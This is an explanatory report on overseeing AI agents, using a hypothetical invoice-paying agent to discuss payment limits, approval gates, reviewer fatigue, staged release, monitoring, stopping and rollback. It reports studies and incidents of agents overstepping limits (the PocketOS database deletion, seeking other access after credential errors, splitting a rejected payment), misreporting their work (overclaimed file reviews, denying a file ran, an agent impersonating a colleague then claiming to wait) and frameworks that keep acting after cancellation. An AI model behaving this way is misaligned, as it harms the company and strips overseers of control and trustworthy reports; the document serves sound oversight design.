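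The SEC's market access rule of 2010, Rule 15c3-5, already prohibited this. It requires brokers to have automated controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset overall credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that have the wrong price or size or look like duplicates. With a few exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over them, so a customer can't loosen its own limits. Knight became the SEC's first enforcement case under the rule and paid $12 million. The case shows that a written requirement to have limits is not effective until the software applies them.

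The EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, is more specific. Most of its controls before a trade have a close counterpart for the invoice agent:

| Control on trading | Counterpart for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Reject orders far from the market price | Reject payments that differ from the purchase order by more than 2% |
| Maximum value and volume of an order | Maximum of €5,000 for a payment without approval |
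| Maximum number of messages to the market | Maximum number of payment requests in an hour |
| Stop a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a named employee restarts it | Stop the agent after 200 payments, until a clerk restarts it |
| Total credit or capital limit (from the US rule) | €50,000 a day and a limit for each supplier |
| Check for duplicate orders (from the US rule) | Check for a second payment of the same invoice |

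Advice on agents rarely includes the fourth control, which would be easy to copy. It does not depend on judging whether any payment is wrong, and it would stop an agent stuck in a loop even if every cumulative limit was set too high.

The comparison works well for payments because a payment, like an order, has a size, but many of an agent's other actions don't. If the agent emails one supplier another supplier's prices, the harm depends on who receives the message and what they do with it, and the request contains no number that measures this. Deleting a supplier record might have no effect, or it might stop a production line. A trading firm can also compare each order with the market price, but an agent's email or edit has no similar reference point.

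A company can instead limit the number of such actions, for example to ten deletions a day, but this works only if the actions are roughly equal. The PocketOS agent sent a single deletion request, so any limit above zero would have let it through. Orders also come in a fixed format with few variations, whereas a command line accepts almost anything. This is probably one reason Tripathi and colleagues had the most trouble with commands.

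Some actions have no useful measure, so the rules for them have to depend on the kind of action and what it affects. The invoice company could let the agent email only the address on file for the supplier whose invoice it is handling, and attach only documents that supplier sent. It could replace deletion with a tool that hides a record for 90 days. These rules don't require an estimate of the harm, but someone has to devise them separately for each tool, and they can't stop the agent from writing something damaging in a permitted email. The company would have to accept that risk, give the agent fixed templates, or have a clerk read each email before it goes out.

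## When does human approval make an agent safer?

An approval gate holds an action until a person accepts or rejects it. The invoice company's rules already send some payments to a clerk, such as those above €5,000. The gate makes the agent safer only if the clerk rejects the payments that shouldn't be made. Tests with coding agents suggest that people who face a long run of routine requests stop few of the dangerous ones, so a company has to limit how many actions it asks people to approve.

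### Before, during and after an action

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that people approve some of an agent's steps in advance, monitor it live with the power to interrupt, and audit its work afterwards with a way to reverse what it did. Prior approval can prevent any loss that the reviewer recognises, but it delays the work. It suits actions that the company can't reverse.

Live supervision works only when harm develops slowly enough for someone to react. Deleting PocketOS's database took about nine seconds. A clerk watching the invoice agent might notice that it had put 30 valid invoices on hold and stop it, but a single wrong payment would go through before the clerk had read it.

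Reviewing an agent's action afterwards can limit a loss if the company can still reverse the action. The invoice company could make this possible by holding each day's payments until four o'clock before sending them to the bank. A clerk could then check the payments without delaying the agent.

Users of coding agents seem to move from approval towards supervision as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections,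 and in another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures don't show that users step in quickly enough to prevent harm.

Frequent human involvement was also normal among the agents companies were using by 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers of 86 agents in pilot or live use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In one case study, the agent only recommends fixes for system faults, and engineers carry them out. Many participants came from the researchers' professional networks, so the percentages may not hold for other companies. The percentages also measure how often people are involved, not how many errors they catch.

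### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an invoice for €7,800 reaches a clerk with a note from the agent that it matches a purchase order. If the agent has misread the invoice, the note will repeat the mistake. The clerk needs to see the original invoice, the purchase order and the account that the payment program will use. The approval should also lapse if the request changes afterwards.

Many approval prompts give reviewers too little information to judge what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. The study included only cases where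 damage occurred, so it can't show how often approval prevented it.

Anthropic faced the same problem when it built an automatic check that can replace approvals in Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. A clerk could judge the documents before opening the agent's note. Reviewers who use AI to save time may lose some of this independence, because a second model may misread the same thing as the first. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers used AI to understand proposed code changes or guide their review.

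Reviewers also need enough time and knowledge. Two minutes is enough to compare an invoice with an order, but not to phone a supplier. A clerk who has never processed invoices may not recognise an unusual one. IMDA advises companies to train employees to oversee agents and to maintain their basic skills, since people who only approve work may forget how to do it.

Finally, reviewers must be free to refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. If the finance director judges clerks by the number of late payments, the clerks have a reason to approve doubtful invoices. The company could exclude invoices that a clerk has questioned from that count.

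The system must also stop an agent from working around a refusal. According to the same study, agents are designed to look for another way after someone denies a request. If a clerk rejects the €7,800 invoice, the agent might schedule two payments of €3,900, each below the limit. To prevent this, the payment program should block every payment for a rejected invoice until a clerk releases the invoice.

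### How often people catch a dangerous request

*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), defines automation bias as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. Approval fatigue is the related habit of accepting requests without reading them because there are so many. A reliable agent makes both more likely. If it makes one wrong payment in 1,000, a clerk who reviews every payment will see about 999 correct ones for each wrong one.

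Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Measuring how well people detect danger requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned a research vendor to test how often people reject an agent's dangerous commands. The vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught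 only six that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what, and they had no stake in the code. People who could lose their own work might read more carefully. Anthropic also used the result to justify making its own automatic check the default, so an independent replication would be valuable. In an earlier Anthropic test, that check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

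Reviewers did considerably better in a randomised experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 34 participants who decided case by case approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the task, stopping about 60%. The share blocked was 25 percentage points lower when other participants wrote permission policies instead. That estimate is imprecise because only 16 people in the initial randomised sample wrote policies, but it gives companies reason to be cautious about letting employees set the rules for their own agents. The invoice company's rules are at least reviewed and tested before anyone relies on them.

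The 60% and 13.6% figures are hard to compare because the two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of dangerous action. The frequency of problems probably also matters, since people may find problems more easily when they are common. Each participant in the randomised experiment saw seven overreaching actions, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

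Too many prompts can also lead users to remove the gate. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and that nearly all of them had rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with every prompt switched off. At the invoice company, the gate should be in the payment program, where a busy clerk can't disable it.

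### How much people can review

Reviewing 500 invoices a day at two minutes each would take almost 17 hours, enough to occupy nearly three clerks for six hours each. If the rules send only 8% of invoices to a clerk, reviewing those 40 would take 80 minutes.

Asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates 500. In the second system, the reviewer is tired by the three-hundredth harmless request and likely to keep approving, so a malicious action late in the queue gets through. These results come from a model of reviewers' attention, not from observing people, but they fit the decline that Anthropic measured over a session.

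Code review is a common form of human approval. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

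| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and approved the rest without close review, although a reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say.

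The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes stayed roughly flat. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that reversals miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The flat share therefore doesn't establish that much of the lost human review was unnecessary. Their review figures also describe one company over time and don't estimate what AI caused.

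Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that, among people who run fleets of agents, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by another person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

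### Whether the right cases reach a person

The clerk's 80 minutes of review are useful only if the dangerous payments are among the 40 that reach the clerk. The share of wrong payments the gate stops equals the share the rules escalate times the share of those the clerk catches. The next table assumes the agent proposes 125 wrong payments a year. The 14% for a tired clerk comes from Anthropic's test, and the other percentages are invented.

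| Arrangement | Wrong payments that reach a clerk | Share the clerk catches | Wrong payments stopped in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tired clerks review all 500 invoices a day | 100% | 14% | About 18 |
| An attentive clerk reviews 40, chosen by a good rule | 90% | 70% | About 79 |
| An attentive clerk reviews 40, chosen by a weak rule | 30% | 70% | About 26 |
| An attentive clerk reviews 40, chosen at random | 8% | 70% | 7 |

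If clerks could stay attentive through all 500, they would stop about 88 wrong payments, slightly more than they stop with the good rule. Selective review is better only because clerks tire and cost money. With these numbers, the rule has to escalate at least a fifth of the wrong payments to do better than tired clerks who review all 500.

An approval rule can use only facts that the company's systems record. It will send a €9,000 payment to a clerk for review, but not a €3,200 payment for goods that the warehouse wrongly marked as delivered. Some teams in the interviews by Pan and colleagues have a second model score its confidence in each answer, then send low-scoring cases to experts. This could catch invoices that fit no written rule, but wrong answers with high scores would still get through, so these teams also have experts review a random sample of the high-scoring cases.

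### Mandatory approval and the problem of scale

ASD's ACSC and its partners want mandatory human approval for decision-making steps and high-stakes actions. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits to check that the oversight still works.

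The two positions agree on high-stakes actions. They would conflict if a company took "decision-making steps" literally, because choosing the next step is most of what an agent does. IMDA's version is easier to follow, and the agencies emphasize matching controls to risk, which suggests they don't expect a person to approve everything.

Even if a company requires approval only for high-stakes actions, its staff may not be able to review every request. If 30 agents each send 40 requests a day and each review takes two minutes, review takes 40 hours a day. The company can hire more reviewers, take authority away from some agents, or classify fewer actions as high-stakes. Reclassifying is the cheapest option and the easiest to get wrong, so the manager who pays for the reviewers shouldn't be able to make that decision alone.

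Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would sharply reduce reviewers' workload for many agents. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. That estimate covers one supplier's traffic, and about half of the calls came from software engineering. This limit would not help the invoice company much, because it can seldom recall a payment. Its rules have to use other criteria, such as the amount.

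### Getting more from the same hours

None of these studies tested which changes to approval reduce losses in live use, but they suggest several that would take little effort. The simplest is to use fewer approval gates and put them at decisions a person can judge. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents. A rejected plan may just mean that the user preferred another approach, but the user has at least read it. For the invoice agent, a comparable decision is whether to accept a new supplier, since many later payments depend on it. Software must then keep the agent within what the clerk approved, because otherwise the approval covers only what the agent said it would do.

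Reviewers can also do more than approve or reject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a mode in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands control to a person, who can change the details of an action before it runs. A clerk who sees the correct amount but the wrong cost centre could correct the cost centre instead of approving the error to avoid a delay.

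The same document warns of attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. A thief might send 200 invoices for €5,100 in one morning and hide the profitable forgery near the end. The company could cap each clerk at 60 approvals a day and hold the rest until a fresh reviewer can check them.

Two-person approval takes a lot of staff time, so it should be reserved for the few most dangerous requests, such as changes to bank details. A second review of five requests a day takes ten minutes, but a second review of all 500 invoices would take almost 17 hours. Two people will share some blind spots, as two checking agents do, and each may relax because the other is checking. The second person should therefore decide without seeing the first person's decision.

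A company can test its reviewers with planted cases, as Anthropic did. IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times can reveal a clerk who approves 40 invoices in four minutes. Override rates are harder to interpret, because a fall from 5% to 1% could mean the agent has improved or the clerk has stopped reading. The company can distinguish between the two by checking whether the clerk catches planted errors.

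The invoice company could plant two wrong payment requests a day and set the payment program to discard any that a clerk approves. If clerks rejected 32 of the 40 planted over 20 working days, their true catch rate would probably be between 65% and 90%. The tests might also improve attention, because they would make wrong requests more common. With the good rule from the table, the share would rise from about one in 90 to about one in 17. Managers should tell clerks that the tests exist and respond to poor results by shortening the queue before they blame anyone, because a clerk who fears punishment for a miss may start rejecting valid invoices.

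Planted errors measure how well clerks catch mistakes, but not how many errors are in the 460 invoices a day that no clerk sees. The company needs a random audit of those invoices. Checking 5% of them would mean 23 invoices a day and take a clerk 46 minutes. The audit will find few individual errors. If the rules missed 60 wrong payments in a year, the clerk would find about three. But if the clerk found none in a year, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,900 of these payments is wrong. If a serious new fault affected one invoice in 20, the audit would probably detect it within a few days.

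Together, the 40 approvals, five second opinions, two planted errors and 23 audited invoices would take about 140 minutes a day. A company that can't spare that time has more agent activity than it can oversee, and it would do better to lower the payment limits than to ask clerks to approve faster.

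## How should agents be released, monitored and stopped?

A clerk who approves payments sees one request at a time, so other people at the invoice company have to decide when to give the agent more authority, notice when its behaviour changes, and shut it down without leaving wrong payments in a queue. Researchers have measured several ways in which agents fail to stop, repeat payments after a restart or misreport their work. But the evidence for graduated autonomy, error budgets, limited first releases, drills and CAST (a method of accident investigation) still comes mainly from experience with other systems.

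### One release record

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools, memory and policy rules. The company should record all five under one release number and log that number with every action. Otherwise, someone investigating a March payment in June can't tell which instructions the agent had when it made the payment.

| Part | What to record | A change that could cause a wrong payment |
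|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings | The new version reads "12.500" as twelve and a half |
| Instructions | Full text | An engineer shortens the text and drops a sentence about credit notes |
| Tools | Version and description of each | The purchase-order tool starts to return amounts without tax |
| Memory | A dated copy | The agent saves a note that one supplier's invoices never need a delivery record |
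| Policy rules | Version in the repository | Someone raises the limit for a single payment |

Like a new version of the payment program, a change to any of these needs a test, approval by someone other than its author, a known release time and a way to undo it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed set of test cases, drawn from core work and past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, prompt templates or underlying documents change. The wording of the output may differ after a change as long as it breaks no constraint. For the invoice agent, engineers should compare the payment requests and ignore differences in how the model explains them.

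Memory is hard to control because the agent changes it while working. A team can't approve every note, but it could delete notes after 30 days and require a clerk's approval for any note that changes how the agent treats a supplier. A rollback should restore parts that worked together. An engineer who restores last month's instructions but keeps this month's tools is running a combination that nobody has tested.

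### Updates the company did not choose

Suppliers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026), and they don't always publish a list of changes when they update a hosted model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that customers write down how the model may behave, test it by category of risk, and block any update that fails. In the paper's exploratory trials across several model versions, targeted tests found faults that overall scores missed.

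A customer can block an update only if the supplier still offers the old version. If it doesn't, the customer can withdraw the agent's authority. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its supplier changes the model, until the agent passes validation again, with no exceptions for agents in the first two tiers. At the invoice company, a full suspension would send 500 invoices a day to clerks, so it might be enough to let the agent prepare payments but not make them. When the supplier announces in advance that it will retire a version, the company can avoid restricting the agent by testing the replacement while the old version is still running.

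Silent updates are harder to notice. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the model's identifier and logging it with every decision, but warns that hosted models may still change without notice. The invoice company could also run the same 100 archived invoices through the agent every night. Some answers will differ between nights even if the model hasn't changed, so the team first needs to measure how many usually do. If two or three usually differ and one morning ten do, someone should investigate.

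Going back to the old model can also cause problems. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared successive versions from six model families at judging how relevant documents are to a search. Reverting a successful upgrade could lose substantially more correct judgments than the upgrade itself had lost. Judging relevance is much simpler than paying invoices, but the same thing could happen with an agent that pays them. After a month with a better model, the company may have started to accept handwritten invoices that the old one can't read.

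### From proposals to payments

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend deploying agents in phases, widening their access and autonomy step by step and reducing both after failures. The invoice company could use three stages, with invented thresholds:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence for moving up | Reasons for moving back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposals only | Prepare payments, which clerks make | 3,000 invoices in a row without a wrong proposal, including a month-end | Not applicable |
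| 2. Small payments | Pay up to €500 to suppliers with at least three earlier payments, and up to €5,000 a day | Three months of audits without a wrong payment; a successful stop drill | A payment to a wrong account, an untested model or a failed drill |
| 3. Wider authority | Pay up to €5,000 at a time and €50,000 a day | No further stage | The same, or twice the usual number of corrections by clerks |

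In the first stage, clerks should decide on each invoice before they see the agent's answer, and software can then compare their decisions with the agent's. A trial of this length can easily miss rare errors, so the second stage is limited to small sums.

Success at one stage doesn't fully prepare an agent for the next. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that evidence that an agent analyzes well is not evidence for letting it act on its own, and that sandbox results apply only to the sandbox. For example, an agent that has only proposed payments has never had to handle a connection that drops just after it sends one, and it might send the payment again.

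An agent should lose authority faster than it gains it. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. Raising a level requires evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but software lowers it automatically when quality falls. The invoice agent could therefore lose its authority over invoices in a second language and keep the rest. Waiting perhaps 30 days before restoring authority would stop the agent from losing and regaining it every week.

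*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a paper on network operations, bases an agent's promotion on sustained measures such as the share of incidents it resolves correctly without human help. Patterns of human overrides trigger a review and possible demotion. Because reviewers also override less when they are tired, audits and planted errors are better evidence than a low override rate.

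Earned authority also tends to accumulate. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) points out that old evidence doesn't expire by itself, so nothing automatically reduces an agent's authority. It recommends a fixed ceiling that good performance can't raise. For the invoice agent, the ceiling could permanently exclude changes to bank details. The agent then couldn't make those changes even if it had been promoted on wrong or manipulated evidence.

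### Error budgets and limited first releases

Google developed site reliability engineering to run its online services. A team sets an objective, such as a service working 99.9% of the time over 30 days. The remaining 0.1%, about 43 minutes, is its error budget. The team may release changes until the budget runs out, and then it stops releasing new features and works on reliability. Because the rule is agreed in advance, the team doesn't have to argue after every outage about whether to keep releasing features.

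The invoice company could set a monthly budget for valid invoices that the agent wrongly puts on hold. At 1% of 10,000 invoices a month, the budget would be 100 wrong holds. If the agent used this up by the twelfth of the month, engineers would make no changes except repairs, and the agent would return to the previous stage.

An error budget suits wrong payments less well. A company that tolerates about one a year would use up its whole budget with a single wrong payment, and a payment to a thief should lead to an investigation however good the rest of the month was. Wrong payments also take time to discover, so the company would have to estimate their number from its random audits.

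Reliability engineers also use canary releases, giving a new version to a small share of users first and comparing its results with the old version's. A new version of the agent that received 5% of the invoices would handle 25 a day. A clerk who checked all 25 would have a 93% chance of finding at least one error on the first day if the agent mishandled one invoice in ten, but a 2.5% chance if it mishandled one in 1,000. A canary release therefore catches frequent errors quickly and limits the damage from rarer ones.

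The company should divide the work between the two versions by supplier, so that two copies of the same invoice go to the same version. Both versions must share one daily limit. If a new version of a website fails, engineers can send its visitors back to the old one. They can also switch back to an old version of an agent, but the company will still have to correct any payments the faulty version made.

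### What to log and when to pause

The payment program already logs each request and decision. To reconstruct what happened, investigators also need the release number, the documents the model received, each tool call and its reply, changes to memory, and clerks' decisions. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

The agencies warn that long reasoning chains and repeated context produce very large logs that make useful information hard to extract. If the model receives 80 kilobytes of text at each of ten steps per invoice, 500 invoices a day would produce 400 megabytes of logs, or 100 gigabytes in a working year. Storage is cheap, but much of this text would be repeated documents, so the company could store each document once and refer to it in the log. It could keep a short entry for every action for several years and the full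 text for one year, which would cover most late complaints.

Some signals should pause the agent without waiting for a person:

| Signal | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| The bank statement shows a payment that the payment log lacks | Stop all the agent's payments |
| Log entries stop while payments continue | Stop all the agent's payments |
| The agent requests a forbidden tool | Pause the agent until a security specialist has read the log |
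| The agent sends the same request five times in ten minutes | Pause the agent |
| The share of invoices on hold rises from 8% to 20% in a day | Return to proposals only |
| The model's identifier differs from the release record | Return to proposals only |

Each false alarm sends work to clerks, so the company should let a new signal raise alerts for a few weeks before it can pause anything.

Research on failed runs suggests that a monitor could often find evidence of an error before the run fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The typical error occurred in the first fifth of the run, which would have left time to intervene.

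In another run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some software. Instead of searching the staff directory, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A rule that paused agents after 20 turns without progress would have stopped it much sooner. However, a language model annotated the 95 runs in the study. All of the runs had failed, so the study can't show how often the same warning signs appear in successful runs, where they would cause false alarms.

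### Checking the agent's account

An agent's own report is a poor substitute for these records. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of files to review. The files fitted within the models' limits, and nobody had broken the tools or pressed the models to lie. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

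An agent's report can also contradict what happened. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents ran a planted file in 62 trials but mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports. One agent claimed that the file had never run, although an independent log recorded 19 executions. Other reports are wrong only about the last step. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done" after sending its work to the wrong place.

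These studies all concern reports of actions, which researchers could compare with a record. An agent's account of its reasoning is harder to check because no independent record exists. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models' explanations left out what had influenced their answers. An investigator can still use such an account as a lead. If the agent explains that it paid an invoice because the warehouse had confirmed delivery, the investigator can check the log to see whether it looked up the delivery record, but can't tell from the log whether that record was the reason it paid.

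The company should also compare the agent's totals with the bank's every day. If the agent reports 412 payments and the bank shows 413, somebody has to find the extra payment before the agent restarts.

### Four parts of a stop

A stop button that only halts the model leaves most of the work undone:

| Step | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the model | New decisions | Tool calls already on their way, scheduled tasks |
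| Revoke the agent's credentials | New requests in the agent's name | Payments that the payment program has already accepted |
| Cancel queued actions | Payments that have not reached the bank | Money already sent |
| Repair the damage | Further losses from wrong records | Effects that nobody can reverse |

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone could halt an agentic system: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies usually control them, and halting one leaves something running or unfinished elsewhere. Cutting the power may also destroy the logs.

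Common software for building agents doesn't stop cleanly either. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks with small programs that needed no model. On all six, at least one kind of tool could still complete its action after the framework had reported a cancellation. In the five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action, if an agent requested two actions at once and only one needed approval, the other went ahead while the person was still deciding. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models, on tasks Khan designed to make it possible. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time. The preprint has a single author, but *Airlock* (2026) reports a similar limit in the Model Context Protocol, under which software that receives a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

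Khan's remedy, a separate program that every action must pass through, blocked all the violations he had measured. The invoice company's payment program can do this for payments. In an emergency, a clerk should first freeze the program's outgoing queue, which takes seconds and is easy to reverse if the alarm is false. Engineers should then stop the agent and revoke its credentials at the same time, because a running agent that gets a credential error may look for another way in, as the agent at PocketOS did. Clerks can sort the frozen queue afterwards and release the valid payments, since cancelling the whole queue would make some of them late.

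The agent may have started other tasks. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with agents under test, recommends keeping a record of these tasks where the agent can't change it. The people or software running the shutdown use the record to cancel running and pending work and disable schedules, then check for anything that could restart. If the invoice agent had scheduled a reminder to retry failed payments at midnight, they would have to cancel that too.

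The system that receives a clerk's stop command should verify who sent it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave away its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Engineers need to test stopping an agent partway through a task. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) suggests stopping it during a tool call, during the wait before a retry, and while an approval request is open, and repeating the last test 30 times to catch timing faults. The stop should withdraw every open approval request. Otherwise, a clerk could approve a payment for an agent that a colleague had stopped an hour earlier.

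### What rollback can't undo

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, which software can always restore to an earlier point, from its changes to the world, which may be impossible to reverse. Restoring only the context can make things worse. *ACRFence* (2026) tested an agent with simulated services, including a bank that recognised duplicate payments by their reference number. After a crash, the framework restored the agent to a point before the payment. The agent then paid again under a new reference, so the bank accepted the second payment. The agent repeated an action that had already taken effect in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The trials used one coding tool and one model, but the cause is not specific to either. The invoice company's payment program should recognise duplicates by supplier and invoice number and ignore any reference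 the agent generates.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, they must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Several of the invoice agent's possible mistakes fail the last condition:

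- The bank can ask for a wrong payment back, but a thief may have moved the money.
- A supplier that has read a competitor's prices will still know them after the company deletes the email.
- If an essential supplier stops deliveries over an unpaid invoice, paying it later doesn't recover the lost production.

Restoring a backup can also destroy good work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the saved copy erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's. A more careful method preserved later edits if they were in different paragraphs from the agent's, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. If the invoice company restored Tuesday's supplier database on Thursday, it would lose two days of clerks' corrections, perhaps including a new bank account that a clerk had confirmed by phone. The company would do better to use the log to find the records the agent changed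 and repair only those.

Researchers have done little work on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memory or other state over time. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

### Manual work and drills

A company that can't manage without its agent will hesitate to stop it. Suppose 500 invoices arrive each day and a clerk needs four minutes to process one by hand. Keeping up would take nearly six clerks working six hours a day. Three clerks could process only 270 a day, leaving 1,150 invoices waiting after five working days without the agent. The company should decide in advance which suppliers to pay first and who can help from other departments. Clerks could also process all the invoices by hand one day a month, which would keep their skills up and show whether the four-minute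 estimate is realistic.

In *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), a column for the operations research association INFORMS, Dave Chatterjee writes that the hardest and most durable failure is a kill switch that exists on paper but that nobody has tested under realistic conditions. He recommends drills that measure how long it takes to stop an agent, not just whether someone can. He gives no data on how many companies have this problem, but his advice is easy to follow. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes time to contain among its proposed security metrics.

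For a drill, a manager could make the agent send small payments to a test supplier whose bank account belongs to the company. Suppose the payments start at 10:15. A clerk notices at 10:52 and presses stop at 10:58, but the last payment leaves at 11:03. Nobody noticed the payments for 37 minutes, so the company probably needs a better warning signal. Payments continued for five minutes after the clerk pressed stop, probably because the stop didn't freeze a queue. The manager would have missed both problems by checking only whether the agent had stopped.

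### Investigating a wrong payment with CAST

After an incident, the company contains the damage and saves the logs, the agent's memory and the release record before anyone restarts the agent. It can then investigate with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which works back from the loss to its causes. CAST is based on the same theory as STPA, which looks for losses that could happen.

In a hypothetical case, a supplier sends a credit note for €4,200 in January because the company has returned some pallets. The agent treats it as an invoice and pays €4,200. When the supplier mentions this in March, it owes the company €8,400, which is the original credit plus the mistaken payment.

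Investigators using CAST begin with the loss, the hazard behind it (a scheduled payment for something the company does not owe) and a plain list of events. They then draw the control structure as it really was in January. For each person or program in it, they ask what it did and why that seemed reasonable, or was possible, at the time:

| Controller | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Scheduled the payment | Its instructions no longer mentioned credit notes, and its output had no field for the type of document |
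| Payment program | Accepted the payment | It compared the amount with the purchase order but didn't check whether the company had already paid for that order |
| Engineer | Removed the sentence about credit notes in December | The instructions had grown long, and the test set contained no credit notes, so every test passed |
| Clerk | Audited the payment and found no fault | The audit screen showed the extracted amount but not the original document |
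| Finance director | Allowed the release without a wider review | Company rules required one only for a new model |

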